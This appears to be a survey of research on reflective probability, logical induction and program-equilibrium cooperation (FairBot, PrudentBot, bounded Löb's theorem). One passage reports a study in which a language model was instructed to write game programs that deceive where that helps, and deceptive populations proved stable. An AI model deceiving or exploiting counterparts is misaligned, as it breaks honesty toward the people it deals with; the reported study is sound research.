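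*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computer program can assign coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. Probabilities are coherent if every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) has probability 1 and if, whenever PA proves that two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities. A second program could then go through the sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, so that the probability of everything kept so far being true is always above zero. One of the two choices always works, because their probabilities, each taken jointly with the sentences already kept, add up to the probability of those sentences. The kept sentences would form a consistent theory that contains PA and settles every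 question of arithmetic, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list such a theory.

A program can still revise its guesses forever so that the probability of each sentence settles on a coherent value. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) treats coherence as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever. Mercier and colleagues consider this nearly useless, because nobody can tell at any finite time how close the current guess is to its final value.

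### The reflection principle

Statements about the reasoner's own beliefs cause a different problem, which goes back to Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth. Suppose a consistent theory that includes arithmetic had a formula True such that, for every sentence φ, it proved that True('φ') is equivalent to φ, where 'φ' is the code number of φ. The coding behind Löb's theorem also lets us write a sentence G that the theory proves is equivalent to "not True('G')". The theory would then prove that G is equivalent to its own negation, which a consistent theory cannot do, so no such formula exists.

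An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* describes the standard responses. One is to define truth for each language only in a richer language, and another is to accept that sentences like G are neither true nor false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found the second response unsatisfying because it also leaves many ordinary self-referential statements undefined, and the language cannot express which ones are undefined. In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" they kept ordinary logic and added a symbol P to the language for the reasoner's own probabilities.

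They wanted these probabilities to satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ, including sentences that contain the symbol P, and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

So a reasoner that gives φ probability 0.7 is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

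This small gap is enough to avoid the paradox. Let H be the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1/2", so H is equivalent to P('H') < 1/2.

- If P(H) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that it is above 1/2. It would then be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0.
- If P(H) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain that H is true. P(H) would then be 1.

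Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner is certain that P(H) lies within any given distance of 1/2, and it thinks there is an even chance that P(H) is slightly below 1/2. If it knew the exact value, it would be certain that H is false, and the contradiction would return.

The principle does not settle every self-referential sentence. The opposite sentence, "my probability is above 1/2", could consistently get probability 0 or 1. In a 2014 blog post, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann looked for a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to analyze such "truth-teller" sentences.

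The proof that a suitable P exists runs as follows:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments for the extended language that give the theory's axioms probability 1. This set is not empty. It is also convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is a member, and it is compact, which roughly means that sequences in it cannot escape to a limit outside it.
2. For each assignment P in the set, list all the true statements of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". Let f(P) be the set of assignments that are certain of everything on this list. At least one exists, because one can interpret the symbol P as this very function. The set f(P) is also convex.
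3. Suppose a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, … approaches P, and a second sequence Q₁, Q₂, … approaches Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) from some n on. From then on each Qₙ is certain of this, and therefore so is Q. So Q is in f(P).
4. Under these conditions, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P is a member of its own f(P). This P is certain of every statement on its own list, as the reflection principle requires.

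Step 3 depends on the strict inequalities. The argument would fail for a principle about exact values, because a sequence of numbers above 1/2 can approach 1/2.

### What the reflection principle left unsolved

The proof shows that P exists but does not construct it, and since P is coherent, no program can compute it.

The reasoner's uncertainty about its own probabilities also forces it to give probability zero to arithmetic having its ordinary interpretation, in which the natural numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, which credits the result to Fallenstein, considers the sentence "this sentence has probability below 1". If its probability were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence is true, which is a contradiction, so its probability must be 1. The reasoner is then certain that this probability is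 below 1, but also that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. The gap between the probability and 1 must therefore be positive yet smaller than every ordinary fraction, which is impossible under the ordinary interpretation. Weakening the rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities avoids this result.

The result did not remove the Löbian obstacle either. To approve a successor that reasons with the same P, a parent needs a general belief that whatever P makes probable is probably true. The reflection principle is true of the reasoner, but the reasoner can't believe it in general form. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the reasoner cannot assign any positive probability to the general principle together with its own coherence. This ruled out a plan to start from a small probability and build up trust by repeatedly treating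 the principle as evidence. Commenters thought that allowing a small fixed error would probably not help, and the procrastination paradox also has a probabilistic version.

Such probabilities also do not guarantee sensible choices. Suppose action A pays $10 unless some sentence with probability 0.1 is true, while action B always pays $5. A is worth $9 on average, but an agent certain that it will choose B assigns choosing A a probability of zero, or one too small to measure. The principle then barely constrains the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it chose A, so it may believe that A would pay nothing. Gary Drescher described this problem soon after the draft appeared.

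### Philosophers' alternatives

Philosophers have handled self-referential probability by adapting existing theories of truth. Saul Kripke's theory assigns truth values in stages, and a sentence gets one only when earlier values determine it. The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", never gets a value. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) applied this construction to a set of possible worlds with probabilities attached. Some sentences then get only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

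Campbell-Moore also argued that principles about probability should use a truth predicate when they move between a statement and its quotation. A reflection principle in this style would start from the claim that "P('φ') lies between a and b" is true, rather than from the statement itself. On this view, the problem comes from how the principle is stated, whereas Christiano and co-authors attributed it to how precisely the reasoner knows its own probabilities.

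*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) builds on a theory in which one guesses which sentences are true and then repeatedly revises the guess. "0 = 0" soon settles on true, while the liar sentence keeps switching. The probability of a sentence reflects how often it is true during these revisions, so 1/2 is the natural value for a liar sentence that alternates. Christiano and co-authors' sentence H also gets 1/2, but as a degree of belief. Of the three approaches, only the reflection principle gives a reasoner a definite number to bet with in such cases, and none helps with a digit of π that the reasoner has not had time to compute.

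### Learning from checked cases

In 2012, Demski proposed a prior that assigns coherent probabilities to unproved mathematics by building theories at random. The procedure starts from some axioms, draws sentences at random with shorter ones more likely, and adds each sentence that is consistent with the theory so far. A sentence's probability is the chance that the finished theory includes it. Programs can approximate this prior, and it does not rule out any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

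But the approximations can be poor for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out that coherence in the limit allows a reasoner to be certain that a program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1, until it can run the program.

Under this prior, checking examples also does not make a general statement more probable. Suppose "every number has property A" is true but unprovable. Its negation is consistent with the axioms, so some of the random theories include it. Checking that 1, 2, 3 and so on have the property does not reduce the weight of these theories, because each checked case is a theorem that all of them already contain. So the probability of the general statement stays below 1 however many cases the reasoner checks. Mathematicians do treat checked cases as evidence, and Jeremy Hahn's December 2013 report for MIRI was about this "scientific induction" in mathematics.

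Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that such learning has a drawback. This appears to be the result from MIRI's July workshop that Demski wrote up. Their argument concerns a program that keeps revising its probabilities, which converge to 1 for every true statement of the form "every number has property A", where a computer can check each case. It uses a sentence S stating that, for every k, the program's probability for S falls below 1/k on some day after day k.

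1. Suppose S is false. Then for some k, the probability of S is at least 1/k on every day after day k.
2. This is itself a true statement whose cases a computer can check, so by assumption its probability converges to 1.
3. Since it implies that S is false, the probability of S must converge to 0. That contradicts step 1.
4. So S is true. Its probability then falls below 1/k for every k, and since it converges, it converges to 0.

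The program ends up certain that a true sentence is false. A computable reasoner that respects even simple implications therefore cannot both learn all such generalizations and keep an open mind about everything it has not disproved. Marcus Hutter and colleagues published an attractive prior in 2013 that does learn them, but Sawin and Demski's result shows that no program can approximate it.

A stronger requirement, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, is that the probability of any general statement equal the limit of the probabilities that its first n cases all hold. Mercier and colleagues showed that a coherent assignment meeting this requirement must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem, nobody can even define such an assignment in the language of arithmetic.

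### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, all at MIRI, chose to keep an open mind. They also wanted good probabilities for statements before they were proved, and got them by treating probabilities as market prices.

A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On each day n the reasoner sets a price for every sentence, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A slow deductive process releases theorems, for example all those with a proof in PA of at most n characters. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. Each trader must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

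A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Its holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems released so far. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is released on day t, the trader never has more than 50t cents at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit even if none of its sentences is proved. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither one alone, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and must together be worth at least $10.

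A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, meaning that no such trader can win without limit while risking only a bounded amount. This weakens the Dutch book requirement, since a bookmaker who knows one more digit of π can still win a bet.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such prices exist by giving an algorithm that computes them. On day n, it takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, makes several versions of each with different budgets, and combines them all into a single trader. To limit the total risk, it gives less weight to traders further down the list and to versions with larger budgets. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit.

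Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist. It applies to a rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each sentence it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these to keep the trader's total gains bounded. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

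Brouwer's theorem applies only if the traders' orders change continuously with the price. Consider a share that pays $1 if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise will trade at every price. If its orders changed continuously, there would be a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it did neither. As with the reflection principle, slightly imprecise access to one's own probabilities avoids the paradox, and a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents.

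Many other guarantees follow from the same criterion:

- **Convergence.** Every price settles down. Otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **Coherence in the limit.** Theorems end up at $1 and disprovable sentences at $0. Sentences that the theory cannot settle end up strictly in between.
- **Timely learning.** Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and each run takes far longer than the last. The inductor learns to give "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" a probability near 1 by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish the run.
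- **Statistical patterns.** If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%. This is the answer that standard probability theory rules out.
- **Self-trust.** Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give φ more than 95%, the inductor already gives φ at least about 95%. It makes an exception for paradoxical sentences about its later beliefs.

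The last guarantee is close to what MIRI had wanted from the reflection principle. But it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, and an agent that builds a successor must also trust the successor's choices.

### Why logical induction is impractical

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unknown time, and it makes poor use of its computing resources. It also cannot choose which questions to think about, a choice Savage's bettor has to make.

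No logical inductor has a computable bound on this unknown time. Suppose that for every provable sentence we could compute a day by which its price would have passed 99%, another for 99.9%, and so on. The price of an unprovable sentence stays below $1 by some margin, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for a missed deadline, but no program can do this for a theory like PA.

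Mercier and colleagues' complaint about probabilities that a program reaches only in the limit therefore applies to logical inductors too, but less strongly, because an inductor's prices on a given day can be useful while still far from coherent. Mercier and colleagues suggested no longer requiring a computable reasoner that learns logic to know every theorem. It would only have to be certain of B once it had learned A and "A implies B". They left this proposal for later work.

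Other recent work tries to use the market idea. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) connects logical induction to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and to boundedly rational inductive agents. Unlike a logical inductor, these agents make decisions, handing each one to the trader that bids most for it. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) recommends logical induction to mathematicians as a way for a program to assign probabilities to what another program will do before it finds a proof.

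## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate without being exploited?

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way. But in MIRI's work on robust cooperation, the theorem also allows two programs to cooperate even though each could gain by betraying the other.

The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 2. They play only once, so neither can punish a defection later.

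In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players should nevertheless cooperate if each knows the other is rational. They are in the same situation, so they will reach the same decision, as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. Many decision theorists reject this argument. It is on firmer ground if each player can see how the other decides, and in 1987 Ken Binmore considered players that are computer programs and exchange their code before the game. (Binmore still thought cooperation irrational.)

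R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program can make this comparison because its code can include instructions for reproducing its own text. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the idea in 2004 and introduced program equilibrium, which treats the choice of a program as a move in a larger game. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the McAfee–Howard program meet this condition. They earn 2 each, while a player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1.

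*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a paper from MIRI's April 2013 workshop, calls this program CliqueBot. It is fragile because both programs defect if one player adds a comment to the code or writes the same program in another language. A list of approved opponents would help a little, but the programmers would have to decide in advance whom to trust.

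A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the move it makes, but two programs that do this never reach a decision, because each simulation starts another.

### FairBot

FairBot, the simplest of the agents that Barasz and colleagues studied, looks for a proof instead. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

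Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with Slepnev's permission. One might expect both programs' searches to fail, because each seems to depend on the other. Critch put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one first gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument.

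In their fuller version, the two FairBots can have different code. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. As before, □ means "PA proves that".

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves that □A and □B together imply "A and B".
3. PA also proves that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B, since a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
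4. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Two programs both cooperate if each cooperates when it can prove that the other will and defects otherwise, although mutual defection looks just as consistent at first. If each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects, the same steps show that both defect.

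The argument uses only what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They cooperate even if they search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, such as PA with the axiom that PA is consistent and PA with the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two theories only need to share a part in which the argument works.

Critch pointed out that this result is awkward for causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. No program can defect against FairBot and have FairBot cooperate, because FairBot has in effect already worked out the other program's choice, as in Newcomb's problem. Yet if two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither printed answer affects the other, so by causal reasoning it may seem that one of them would do better to print "defect".

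### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 points when it could safely get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues used a deliberately silly example to explain why this is a fault. A person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make that person much sicker, but almost certainly won't. This can be modeled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot and the person cooperates by spreading it, but nobody would infect their friends to repay a virus for not mutating.

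PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The DefectBot check rules out CooperateBot, but it needs PA+1 for FairBot to pass. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but concluding that it does not also prove the opposite requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used plain PA for this check, it would defect against FairBot and its own copies. With PA+1 the check succeeds, and the rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots.

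Each cell below gives the row program's action, then the column program's (C for cooperate, D for defect), and the row program's points.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, D: 0 |
| DefectBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 |
| FairBot | C, C: 2 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
| PrudentBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

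Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the other programs.

### Modal agents and the search for a best one

All four programs are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it or against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot is not one, because it treats two programs differently even if they always act alike.

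The outcome between any two modal agents is well defined, and a computer can find it without searching for proofs. The calculation goes through numbered stages, and at each one □φ counts as true if φ was true at every earlier stage, so at stage 0 it is true for every φ. Each agent's action therefore depends only on earlier stages. The actions eventually stop changing, and the final ones are the real outcome. For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, but DefectBot defects at that stage, so FairBot defects from stage 1 on. Two FairBots cooperate at stage 0, and therefore at every later stage. PrudentBot takes until stage 2 to settle on defecting against CooperateBot. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote a program that checked the results.

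Barasz and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot must check how its opponent plays against another program in order to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent plays against the agent itself, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

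Is there a best modal agent? Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles:

- Opponents can reward or punish anything. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so a sensible agent does badly against it. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently, some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.
- Whether an agent is safe depends on which opponents it can meet. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but an ordinary program can do so by recognizing FairBot's exact code and cooperating with nothing else.
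- Any agent can give up too early. WaitFairBot defects through stage K of the calculation and then applies a rule like FairBot's. By then FairBot's own condition has failed, so both defect. For a large enough K, the same happens to every modal agent that defects against DefectBot.

They thought PrudentBot might still be good enough in practice, since they did not expect it to meet a TrollBot unless someone had built one on purpose. But they could not state this formally. They also said they had not shown that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate ("In a word, no, not yet"), because real agents rarely exchange code reliably and the proof searches could take far too long.

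### Limits on proof length

As defined so far, FairBot cannot be run as a real program because its search never ends if no proof exists. Critch therefore studied a version that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none.

Löb's theorem no longer applies directly, because the shortest proof in PA that two such FairBots cooperate might be too long for either to find. Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the theory proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the theory also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

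The bound works because a general proof covers all values of k at once. Applying it to one value only requires writing out that value, which takes about log k characters. Writing 10¹⁰⁰ in binary takes 333 digits, while a FairBot with that budget can read proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ characters, so for large k the proof of cooperation fits easily. Critch extended the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation, provided that their budgets, which need not be equal, are large enough and grow suitably with the length of the opponent's code.

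The theorem assumes that the theory can write numbers compactly, use abbreviations, and verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch thought it reasonable to expect this work to be proportional to a proof's length in practical systems, but did not prove it for a particular one. The theory must also prove that some of the proof lengths in the argument eventually exceed others. This appears to be what Levine means by "internal domination", which someone must still establish for a specific system. Levine also refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", but the statement of the problem does not explain the repair.

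*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) filled much of this gap. It defines one concrete proof system and proves the bounded theorem for that system in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its bound on the work needed to verify a proof is a degree-16 polynomial in the proof's length, much weaker than the linear bound Critch expected. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is some power of log k. But even without any constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k is above 10³², so a bound like this is far from giving a practical budget.

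Levine's open problem is to find two numerical bounds. The first is how long the shortest proof of φ can be if a theory proves □φ → φ in k symbols. The second is the budget above which two bounded FairBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a threshold exists but did not compute it, so the problem still appears to be open.

PrudentBot is harder to bound than FairBot. Its DefectBot check often needs a proof that some other search failed, and that proof can be longer than any the failed search considered. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So the program defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

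In Duclaux and colleagues' version, both of PrudentBot's searches have the same budget. Two such PrudentBots, or one paired with a bounded FairBot, cooperate if the proof they need fits within the budget and defect if it doesn't. Showing that the proof fits would require settling the open question of whether a theory can prove, in about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length n. The table above, which covers unbounded programs, is therefore a poor guide to what runnable PrudentBots would do.

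Duclaux and colleagues did settle another match. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had asked what happens when DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation", another name for the bounded FairBot) meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged. In the new proof system, exchanging the actions throughout a valid proof gives a valid proof of the same length, so the programs must play opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects. It therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever budget they share. The argument depends on the proof system treating the actions symmetrically, which Duclaux and colleagues designed it to do.

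They also corrected an example from the 2022 paper, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against everyone once its budget is large enough. If the program defects, "I cooperate" is false, so the whole statement is true. By the bounded Löb's theorem, the program then finds a proof of the statement and defects.

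### Simulation, and whether different designs get along

Programs can cooperate by simulating each other if they sometimes skip the simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes the ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

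The program runs a small risk of exploitation because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε on average against it. As long as ε is at most one half, this is no more than the 2 points from cooperating, so mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium. Levine reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have since characterized which equilibria such programs can reach, and that supporters of simulation consider it more robust and easier to understand than Löbian proofs.

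Oesterheld showed that a program that simulates its opponent still cooperates with FairBot, which searches for proofs. PA proves that if the simulator's cooperation is provable, then FairBot cooperates. PA also proves that if FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates anyway. By Löb's theorem, the simulator's cooperation is provable, so both programs cooperate. Because the simulator occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot needs a small change to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability instead of always.

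Some pairs of reasonable designs fail to cooperate. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* considered an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves the opponent's cooperation. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copies, but PrudentBot defects against it, because PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to show that the agent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues had noted that PrudentBot can safely use a much stronger theory for this check and so cooperate with more opponents. It would then cooperate with this agent, but WaitFairBot shows that no fixed theory would let it cooperate with every such agent.

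### Programs written by language models

People had designed most of these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write them. In the reading test, models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without comments or class names, and 84% with every name scrambled.

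For the writing test, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game of collecting coins on a grid. It could revise its program after seeing the opponent's previous one. It was instructed either to maximize its score, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to deceive where that helped. Programs written under the cooperative instruction lost some points to the others, but not many. In a simulation where successful types spread, programs written simply to maximize score took over the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were each stable.

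These experiments don't show that language models can find the equilibria discussed above, because players who meet for ten rounds can reward and punish each other without reading any code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model's programs soon did this by becoming simple variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program as the best reply to the opponent's code, using scores and software tests as feedback. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but players in such games mostly want the same outcome, so they have little reason to exploit each other.

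### When programs see only part of the code

A program may know only that its opponent resembles it, or how the opponent behaved in some tests. In 2023 Oesterheld and co-authors studied games in which each program sees a single number measuring how similar the two programs are. Duclaux and colleagues generalized this by giving each program a probability for each opponent it might face. The program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α.

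The tests covered eight programs, with signals based either on how similarly two programs behave or on how similar their code is. Full cooperation appeared suddenly as the signals improved. With behavioral signals and α at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough for behavioral signals and 7% for code signals. Programs that required certainty needed a signal that identified the opponent exactly.

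The sharp threshold depends partly on the open question about short consistency proofs, which decides the outcome of a few matches. For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that these proofs do not fit within the budget. Under the opposite assumption, good signals still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.
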